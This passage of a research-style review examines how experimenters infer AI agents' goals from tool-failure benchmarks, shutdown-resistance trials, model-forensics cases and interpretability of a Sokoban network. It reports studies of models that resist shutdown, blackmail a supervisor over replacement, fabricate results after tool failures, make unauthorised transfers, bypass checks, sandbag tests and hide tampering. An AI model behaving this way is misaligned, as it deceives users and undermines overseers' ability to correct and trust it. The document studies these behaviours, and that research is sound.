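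As with the robot's gripper, she can delete the tool from the list or leave it there and make it fail. The model can notice a missing tool before it does anything, by comparing the request with the list. It can discover a failing tool only by calling it, and then has to retry, find another way or give up. She can also let the tool work for a while, then make it fail without warning. By then the model's context contains many successful calls, so the test shows whether it can abandon an approach that has been working.

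### Missing tools and failing tools

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. A model can complete one task in each pair. The other differs in one detail that should make the model stop and either explain the problem or ask a question. In some pairs this detail is a missing tool, and in others it is a tool that fails when called. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

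On average, the models handled 67% of the pairs with a missing tool and 56% of those with a failing tool. Some of the errors came from models that couldn't do the ordinary task. The following table leaves those cases out and shows how often a model that completed the ordinary task also stopped when it should have:

| Model | Tool missing | Tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 96.2% |
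| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 31.0% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 40 pairs and one attempt per task, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.1 nearly always stopped when a tool failed and often overlooked a missing tool, while DeepSeek V3.2 did the reverse. An experimenter who tried only one of these changes could easily misjudge either model.

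The benchmark also includes other reasons to stop, such as ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence. Across all of them, the models stopped and told the user in 59.9% of cases. In 17.8% they held back from the critical action but never mentioned the problem, and in 19.7% they carried on regardless. In the remaining 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have held back.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, includes conversations in which a necessary function is missing. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model passes if it reports the gap, finds a valid workaround or delivers part of the result. It fails if it calls an invented or unsuitable tool, or gives no response. The paper doesn't give a separate pass rate for these conversations, but it does for simpler questions in which no available function suits the request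 and the model shouldn't call any. Four models passed between 63% and 75% of these questions.

The harness affects such rates too. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 93.7% of the simpler questions in the leaderboard's own harness and 77.7% in the one that Zhu and colleagues built. Scoring rules also differ between tests. A workaround can pass in the missing-function conversations, but Liu and colleagues count a workaround as a failure to stop.

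### Failures that look like results

A tool can also fail without returning an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for values such as an account balance. Only one tool could supply the value, and it never returned a usable one. When the tool returned an error, the model reported the failure honestly every time under the main prompt. When the tool returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45% of the answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if the model makes up a balance, passes on garbled text as the balance, or gives a false excuse, such as not being allowed to look up balances.

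Across all kinds of failure, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. This fell to 0.9% when one extra sentence in the prompt made the model state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The model could evidently recognise most of the bad values, but it didn't reliably check for them unless the prompt required it.

The model had no other way to find the balance, so the only honest response was to report the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models tasks with files, databases and web requests, each with an alternative route. In 2,100 runs with a fault, the models found the right answer in 46%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%.

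Kaynar and colleagues then kept the fault at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. The models gave a false answer in 35% of runs when the tool returned part of the data, and in 16% when it returned a refusal. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Such an error is evidence that the agent didn't notice the missing data, but not that it was willing to invent an answer.

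This may explain why an instruction to report missing data and never make up values had mixed effects. After a refused file request, the instruction lowered the rate of false answers from 15% to 6%. With partial data, the rate stayed about the same (38% without the instruction and 40% with it).

### Tools that stop working partway through

People who take the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test sort cards by a rule that the experimenter changes without telling them. Psychologists call the ability to adapt to the change *set-shifting*. Ye (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*.

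The agent handles 90 requests in one session, and each request counts as a turn. A typical request is to find a time on Tuesday morning for a 75-minute meeting between Hiroshi and Lena, and to draft a message proposing it. The agent has fifteen tools for finding a time, split into groups A, B and C of five tools each. They all take the same inputs and do the same job under different names, but only one group works at any moment. Tools in the other two groups return only a failure message. Separate tools for checking preferences, time zones and rooms always work.

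Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B takes over without announcement. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three branches. A works again in one, C works for the first time in another, and B keeps working in the control. The two branches with a shift split in the same way after turn 65 and run until turn 90. Branches from the same saved session share their history up to the save, so if they differ consistently over many runs, the shift must be the cause. Without the control, the experimenter couldn't rule out that the agent gets worse just because the session is longer.

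Ye uses four measures:

- The *target share* is the proportion of calls to the fifteen interchangeable tools that go to the working group.
- *Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of the target shares in successive windows, where a window is the stretch of turns between one possible shift and the next. An agent with a share of 0.5 after the first shift and 0.25 after the second scores 0.125.
- The *completion rate* is the proportion of turns in which the agent calls at least one working tool from the fifteen and every supporting tool it needs, without doing anything forbidden.
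- The *single-routine rate* is the proportion of windows in which the agent calls the same combination of groups on every turn.

The next table gives the single-routine rate over all windows and the completion rate for turns 41 to 65, from 16 runs per model:

| Model | Single routine | Completed, B still works | Completed, A works again | Completed, C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
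| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 varied its calls far more than the other models and handled the shift to C best. Its completion rate was lower, at 69%, when the working group returned to A before moving to C.

DeepSeek and Gemini often kept using B after it had stopped working. Most of MiMo's failures can't count as persisting with B, because it had clearly settled on B in only 2 of its 16 runs before the shift to C.

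### Why calling everything can look like flexibility

An agent that calls a tool from every group on every turn will always reach a working one, so it can complete all 90 turns without noticing any shift. The single-routine rate isn't a reliable measure of whether such an agent is flexible or rigid, because always calling all three groups counts as one routine, while varying the mixture at random does not.

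GPT-5.5 responded to the shift to C. It called all three groups on 51% of the turns that followed, compared with 16% in the control branch. But only a quarter of its calls to the interchangeable tools went to C. If it had gone straight to C after finding that C worked, the share would have been close to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 had a target share of 0.97 over six runs when A started working again, but it too spread its calls after the shift to C.

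Spreading calls across groups may be sensible, because an extra call protects against the next failure and the test discourages it only by asking for efficiency in the default prompt. The agent may also assume that the groups complement each other. Ye tested this with five groups of cloud-storage tools. GPT-5.5 called all five on each turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent has learned which tool works should therefore limit the number of calls or penalize each one.

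### What one instruction changed

Ye then added an instruction to the prompt. It told the agent to keep using the tool that had most recently succeeded, to switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups. Set-shifting accuracy, averaged over all branches, changed as follows:

| Model | Default prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
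| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek had the same parameters with and without the instruction, so their low accuracy without it came from their default behavior, not from an inability to do better. In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used only C after that. In some runs without the instruction, it never switched from the group it started with.

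Much of the gain for GPT-5.5 probably comes from the ban on mixing groups, since GPT-5.5 had rarely kept to one routine before. The instruction also gives the agent the right strategy, so the result doesn't show that either model would have worked it out. MiMo and Gemini may have been unable to tell which group was working, or may have failed to follow the instruction.

Clearer error messages didn't have the same effect. On the path from A to B to C and back to A, Ye made the failing tools report that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.05 with these messages and 0.06 without them, and DeepSeek's hardly changed either. Ye ran GPT-5.5 only five times and DeepSeek only four times with the new messages. Still, the models seem to have known that the tools were failing but to have had no rule for what to do about it. With partial data, the problem was the opposite, and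 an instruction didn't help.

### When a substitute reveals a goal

If an agent loses a tool and reaches the same outcome by another route, a fixed sequence of calls can't explain its behaviour. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find another route. The agents can call 4,450 functions to answer questions, and every question has at least two solutions with no function in common. The experimenters disable the first function the agent tries to solve the problem with, and return an error message with an instruction to try a different one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o, both now old models.

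These failures are weak evidence that the agents had no goal. In more than half of them, the agent's searches never found the right function. Qwen2.5, another model, lost little accuracy when it had only three functions to choose from and didn't need to search.

Wang and colleagues also tried questions for which the agent had only useless functions. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns. Qwen2.5 may have been more committed to answering, or it may not have realised that it couldn't.

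A substitute action is better evidence of a goal when it is very different from the original action and is useful only for reaching the outcome. Kaynar and colleagues set up tasks in which file permissions stopped the agent from reading a file. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 10% of the time when it was also prevented from changing those permissions, and 82% of the time when it could change them. Changing a file's permissions is a different kind of action from reading it, and here it helped only by making the data available. Llama-3.1-8B rarely managed this, and its success rate rose only from 0% to 4%.

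However, somebody may have locked the file on purpose. A substitute can achieve the requested outcome and still violate a condition of the request. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to bypass a required verification step. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. They may have prioritised the transfer over the check, or they may simply have continued with the remaining steps.

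In one of Ye's runs, DeepSeek looks more like an agent that finishes tasks out of habit. The user wanted a meeting on Tuesday morning. DeepSeek called two tools from group A, which hadn't worked since turn 15, and noted "All failed." It still drafted the message, using an afternoon time from the time-zone tool's output. It did much the same on all 25 turns after the shift, changing only the names and dates. In a similar run, MiMo drafted a message about a lack of available times, although its tools had failed and returned no calendar information. Both models wrote the message that normally ends the task, but without the meeting time it was supposed to include.

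To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can offer a good substitute alongside one that merely allows the agent to finish. Suppose an agent has to send a customer their current balance, and the balance tool fails. A second tool lists every transaction, so the agent could add them up. A third returns the balance from last month's statement. The experimenter compares what the agent does in three situations:

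1. Both substitutes are available. An agent that aims to send the right balance adds up the transactions, although looking at the old statement is easier and more like the original call.
2. Only the statement is available. The same agent reports that it can't find the current balance, while one with a habit of finishing sends last month's figure.
3. All the tools work, but the agent learns that the customer has just received the correct balance. An agent that cares about the outcome has no reason to send it again, as in Ward and colleagues' test for intention.

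She should also change the tools' names and their order in the list between runs, in case the agent chooses by name or position. She should confirm that the agent knows the statement is out of date, since otherwise sending the old figure could be an honest mistake.

If the agent responds to the outcome in all three situations, a habit of finishing what it starts is a poor explanation for its behavior. But its goal came from the user's request, and the agent may drop it as soon as the next request arrives.

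## Inferring motives by changing options and consequences

Shutdown removes all of an agent's options at once, whereas an agent that loses one tool can sometimes finish its task with another. A model that acts to prevent its own shutdown may have misread its instructions, may be trying to finish its task, or may have a goal of staying in operation for its own sake. Because the behavior looks the same in each case, investigators change the information the model has and the consequences it faces, and see which changes make it stop resisting shutdown.

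### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A model works through a list of maths problems and has to request each one. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut it down. It counts as resisting if it still answers later problems.

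OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction also put shutdown first even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

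Models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere with the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general rules, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, since developers usually expect the system prompt to carry more weight. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of trials despite being explicitly told not to.

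Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test in 2025 and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. When the instructions told the model in advance to allow a shutdown and it still didn't comply at once, it wrote that it had to finish the problems, or at least save its progress. The researchers then varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 runs of each version:

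| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, and shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

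In the last three versions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. The 7% in the first row isn't comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' figures, because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even handing in the answers early.

A result of 100% in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. That rate would matter for a model with millions of users, but it hardly affects the argument about motive.

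The two groups disagreed about whether clearer instructions eliminate the behaviour. When the DeepMind team tried Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts in its own test, they worked less well than the DeepMind prompts. One difference is that the DeepMind prompts explained how to comply. In some earlier runs, Gemini had done nothing because it interpreted inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of the apparent resistance was a misunderstanding of how to comply. But the DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, which had resisted the most.

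### Explanations that make the same predictions

The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. Critics replied that the model could have reasoned *instrumentally*: it worked out that it had to keep running in order to finish, but gave more weight to a clear order. The possible explanations predict the following:

| Why the model resists | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown clearly has priority |
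|---|---|---|
| It can't tell which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
| It has a strong drive to finish tasks | Complies | May resist |
| It reasons that it must keep running to finish, but a clear order outweighs this | Complies | Complies |
| It strongly wants to keep running for its own sake | Resists | Resists |

The results are evidence against a strong desire to keep running in the three models that DeepMind tested, though the instructions could have overridden a mild one. The results don't distinguish the first explanation from the third. Grok 4's 67% is consistent with a strong drive to finish, but a model that is simply bad at following instructions could produce the same figure.

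The two sides disagree partly about whether the difference matters. The DeepMind side distinguished between goals a model takes from its prompt and goals it carries from task to task. If a goal comes from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that limits it. The critics answered that a model doesn't need a lasting goal. Almost any task is easier for an agent that is still running, so a model could conclude anew in every session that it should keep running, and developers can't foresee every harmful shortcut a task might make useful.

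The prompts in both studies mentioned shutdown by name, so the results don't show whether a general rule works in situations that its author didn't foresee. In the debate that followed, both sides expected a general rule, such as "your real goal is to obey the user's intent", to fail in this test. The critics thought only an explicit ban would change the behaviour, and the other side thought the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

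The experimenter could also show the same instructions to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the user would want. If the copy answers that the user wants the shutdown, unclear wording is a poor explanation for the working copy's resistance. She could also tell the working copy that another model will solve the remaining problems. As in the test for intention, the problems will then be solved whether or not the model resists. This removes the reason to resist for a model that only wanted the problems solved, but not for one that wants to keep running for its own sake.

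Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which nothing serious was at stake and most of the trouble after the first instruction came from a single model. He also describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. When Anthropic's researchers gave models no particular goal and described a replacement with the same goals, most models still resorted to blackmail, which an unfinished task can't explain. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

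### From written reasoning to experiments

The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* gives a procedure for this kind of inquiry, also called *model forensics*. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then test each one by editing the environment or the prompt. They use the reasoning only as a source of hypotheses because models don't always write down what drives their choices. Since nobody knows the true motive, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

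In one of its six environments, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has to add an automatic check to a software library. The library already contains many errors, and the check blocks the model's work until somebody fixes them. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a way around the check. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, so the investigators tested whether it was avoiding effort:

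1. They reduced the number of errors. The rate of workarounds fell steadily, as it should if the model was weighing the work involved.
2. They described the situation and asked Kimi what someone else should do. It never recommended leaving the errors, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the task.
3. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss a workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after a workaround, but Kimi didn't.

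The first two results are evidence that Kimi really preferred less effort. The third is weaker evidence that Kimi didn't think it was acting against the user's wishes. Kimi may instead have suspected a test or not understood what the choice of review implied.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz used the same approach to study a case of deception. A model takes a simple maths test and finds a note from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance deliberately made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The model must then report whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek's R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

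R1 might have objected to the weapons, or it might not have realised that the question covered the note. To check the second possibility, the investigators changed the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it did understand the question. In its reasoning, R1 often wrote that it was the same model as the earlier instance and should act consistently, which suggested another motive. To test this, the investigators kept the weapons in the story but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of what it had been, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

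R1 expressed doubt about the note slightly more often with the new author (16.6% of runs, compared with 12.2% for the first), but the difference is too small to explain the drop. When the investigators repeatedly regenerated R1's sentences about the earlier instance until it reasoned without them, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. These sentences evidently contributed, but R1 still lied in a third of runs without them, so a wish for consistency isn't a full explanation. R1 also concealed the tampering much less often when the investigators removed the note's last line, in which the earlier instance wrote that it hoped the reader would understand.

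### Several motives at once

As with Alice's donation to charity, a motive can go unnoticed if a model has other reasons to do the same thing. In another of Singh and Kroiz's cases, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the investigators replaced the discovery with something harmless. When they removed the ethical problem but left the other concerns, the rate fell to 35%.

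Moving the client to Sweden seemed to make little difference, lowering the rate from 65% to 59%. But after the investigators removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. If they had tested the country only in the original story, they would probably have dismissed it as a factor.

They also changed who would receive the email. Kimi added the warning in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 65% for investors, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If Kimi's goal had been to expose the surveillance, warning the reporter and regulator should have been at least as useful. The pattern is consistent with Kimi warning people who could lose money, although the large effect of the ethical details shows that this wasn't its only motive.

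### Do the consequences matter to o3?

In a third case, the investigators tried to explain *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had to answer ten easy arithmetic questions. It learned from documentation that if it scored above 50%, the developers wouldn't deploy it and would train it to forget arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the rule applied to scores below 50% instead, R1 scored that low in only 5 of 432 runs, so it could do the arithmetic.

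R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Singh and Kroiz tried to clear this up with two kinds of edit, neither of which told the model to do its best. In one, they removed a sentence about deployment from the prompt, made the documentation longer and marked the consequences as a note for developers. In the other, they moved the consequences to a record of past changes, with a comment that the rule still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see it. The model still knew what a high score would lead to, and the edits changed only what the user seemed to want. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 4.2% and o3's to zero. Singh and Kroiz concluded that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all the sandbagging.

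A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of training models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims, objected to the conclusion about o3. That study kept the instructions the same and changed the consequences of a high score. The model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the score led to something unrelated. The researcher argued that if o3 were merely confused about what the user wanted, the other consequences should have confused it too.

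The investigators replied that the prompt had opened by saying the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. They argued that only a threat to deployment conflicted with that sentence, so only that threat would confuse the model. The critic then produced results from prompts without the sentence, with 200 runs per version. These still showed no significant sandbagging when the consequences were unrelated, but many versions showed it when deployment or unlearning was at stake. The investigators accepted that this answered their point and that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They stood by their conclusion about R1, whose full reasoning they could read, unlike o3's.

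Both sets of results may be right. Suppose o3 lowers its score only if it wants to avoid the consequence and can also read the documentation as permission. Then either clarifying the user's wishes or removing the threat would stop the behaviour. Each edit shows that one condition is necessary in that setting, but not that it is the whole cause.

The critic also argued that investigators can nearly always find some edit that stops bad behaviour, and that a model with a real motive may convince itself that the user approves. The first worry is less serious here, because the investigators designed their edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. The second is harder to answer, because an edit that removes an excuse may leave the motive in place, and the model may act on it again when another excuse is available.

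### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do after an edit. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 explains a short program with a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs are named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually claimed that it returns 2 to 9. One explanation is that the names misled Gemma, in which case neutral names should prevent the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 with "a" and "b".

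Their system finds and investigates such cases automatically. It collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, and a separate judge checks how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, a model had helped to secretly bypass a safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the model's instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

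For scoring, Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out results in between. Renaming Gemma's inputs lowered its error rate by 83 points, so the claim that renaming would change the error rate counts as true. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no clear reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a small change in wording.

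A predictor then reads the original conversation and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. If an explanation improves these estimates, it contains useful information about the causes of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with three tools that describe a model's activations. None of them made the estimates better than reading the conversation alone, partly because their descriptions often included both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely included the claim that one caused the other.

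The method evaluates explanations by a measurable result instead of by how convincing they sound. But it can only distinguish explanations that predict different results for the edits somebody has tried. "The instructions were unclear" and "a clear order outweighed its reasons to keep running" would get the same score on the DeepMind shutdown experiments, since both predict every result. Comparing them would require an edit for which they predict different results, such as telling the model that someone else will finish the task.

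### When the model suspects a test

An odd interface can also change behaviour by making the model suspect a test. For example, few users would give a model a list of easy sums and then announce partway through that the next one will switch it off. In the DeepMind experiments, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. When it was instructed in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, but it considered this possibility in 89% of them. A model may resist shutdown if it thinks it is solving a puzzle and that resisting is the solution. If it thinks it is taking a safety test, it may comply because it expects the testers to want this.

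A common check is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Singh and Kroiz did this with the email to investors and found almost the same behaviour in both. They distinguish a model that merely notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the experimenters are measuring and adjusts to it. Only the second kind has a clear way to distort the result, and they think Kimi K2.5 was the first kind. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, in which case both groups include runs where the model suspected a test, and the comparison shows little.

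The comparison becomes impractical if the model nearly always mentions the possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 without such a remark. An estimate from 40 runs can easily be off by 15 percentage points, and those runs may be unusual in other ways.

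Bad behaviour can still do harm when a model suspects it is being tested, though. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected with the test (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

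That second result is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the setting, since the model could answer correctly when asked, though it may not have considered the question while working. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

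Experimenters can at least measure how much of an effect comes from strangeness. In the shutdown test, one group of runs could include an equally unexpected message that doesn't threaten the model, such as a notice that the next request will change the screen's colour. If the model becomes just as reluctant to continue, the shutdown wasn't the reason, but if it resists only the shutdown, strangeness alone can't explain the difference. A model that recognises shutdown tests could still behave differently in that condition, so experimenters would also need a version in which the shutdown has an ordinary reason, such as a scheduled restart during a long job.

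## The same agents studied from outside and from inside

A language model that suspects it is being tested may comply for reasons that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers who have an agent's weights can also read and edit its activations. They have studied a few agents both this way and by disturbing the agents' actions and observations. The Sokoban network is the best-studied case. "Horizon" here means how far ahead a represented plan extends.

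### The plan inside the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network solves more levels after a pause, so it must compute something useful during the pause. To find out what, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to read which way a box will next move from each square. These readings form chains of arrows that lead from boxes to targets. On difficult levels, the probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

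A probe could in principle work out such arrows from the layout of the board alone. Bush and colleagues tested this on their own version of the network by training similar probes on only the board. Those probes did much worse, so most of the computation for finding a route happens inside the network.

With more thinking steps, the arrows reach further and match the network's later moves better, so the network evidently extends and corrects its plan during a pause. Something similar happens when it walks in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the plans from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalises both missed moves and false ones. Plans scored 51 when the network began to circle, compared with 68 at the same time step in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step while the network circled, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Some of this difference may come from the lower starting point,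 since a poor plan has more room to improve.

Another probe was used to detect whether the network was currently pacing. It scored 31, while always answering "pacing" would have scored 13. The network tends to pace when its plan is poor, but there is little sign that it represents its own pacing.

Bush and colleagues also saved their network after every million steps of early training. The versions with more readable plans also solved more extra levels after a pause. This links the benefit of pausing to the plan more directly than either finding alone, although the plans' readability and the benefit of pausing could both have increased simply because the network was getting better at the game.

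### Editing the plan

To test whether the network uses this plan, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations at a box's square so that the probe read a different direction. The network then pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box against a wall. They also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without trapping the box, which raised the rate to 82%. Editing the player's planned walking direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by this more lenient measure.

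Bush and colleagues had far more success with the player's route. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make the network choose the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and its vector for the right direction to the start of the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of about the same size. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, depending on which of its three layers they edited:

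| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The two studies got very different results from editing the player's planned route, partly because they edited it at different moments. While the player is pushing a box, the plan for the box determines where the player goes, so editing the plan for the player has little effect. Bush and colleagues edited the player's plan in levels where the player first had to walk to the boxes. Their levels also offered a second route that worked, and they edited several squares, some at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square on difficult levels, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit.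 A low success rate may therefore result from how and when researchers made the edit, even if the network uses the information.

Random vectors sometimes pushed the network onto the long route, so disturbance alone can be enough. The effect of the probe's vectors is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

### How the network chooses between routes

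In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network compared alternative plans. They revised this conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), after tracing the connections inside the same network. The network stores its state in 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 channels represent routes. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

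The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves next to each box and possible last moves next to each target.
2. It extends both ends a few squares at a time until they meet.
3. If one end runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along the route and erases it.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

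The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible in the activations at first, but one disappeared within two steps. When they deleted the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

This comes close to search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. The network represents competing routes, drops those that run into obstacles and selects one. But it doesn't seem to compare how much reward each route would bring. Every move reduces the reward, yet activations are no weaker along a long route than along a short one. The network usually selects the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

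An observer who only watched the network take short routes might conclude that it counts each step against a route. That explanation would fit most of its choices, but so would explanations based on several other rewards. Evidence from inside the network suggests that the preference comes from a race between routes, like the race between old and new responses in people under time pressure. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a long route gets a head start.

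Evidence from inside the network also helps explain a failure. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on larger boards, with corridors that zigzag from one side to the other. It solved these up to 15 × 15 squares and failed from 16 × 16 on, however long it could wait. When the researchers made the connections that extend a route 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level. The limit may therefore lie in how well the network can sustain a long route, since its algorithm for building one still works at that size. From outside, the same failure looks like a fixed limit on how far ahead the network can plan.

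The main parts of this mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained the same way. But these results all come from one puzzle and one kind of network, whose layers mirror the board, making plans unusually easy to find.

### A language model on a grid

A language model's layers have no built-in map of the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids drawn in text. The model was given the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes.

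They first changed the grids without changing the difficulty, by reflecting or rotating them, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. The model did about equally well each time, so a habit such as heading for one corner can't explain its success.

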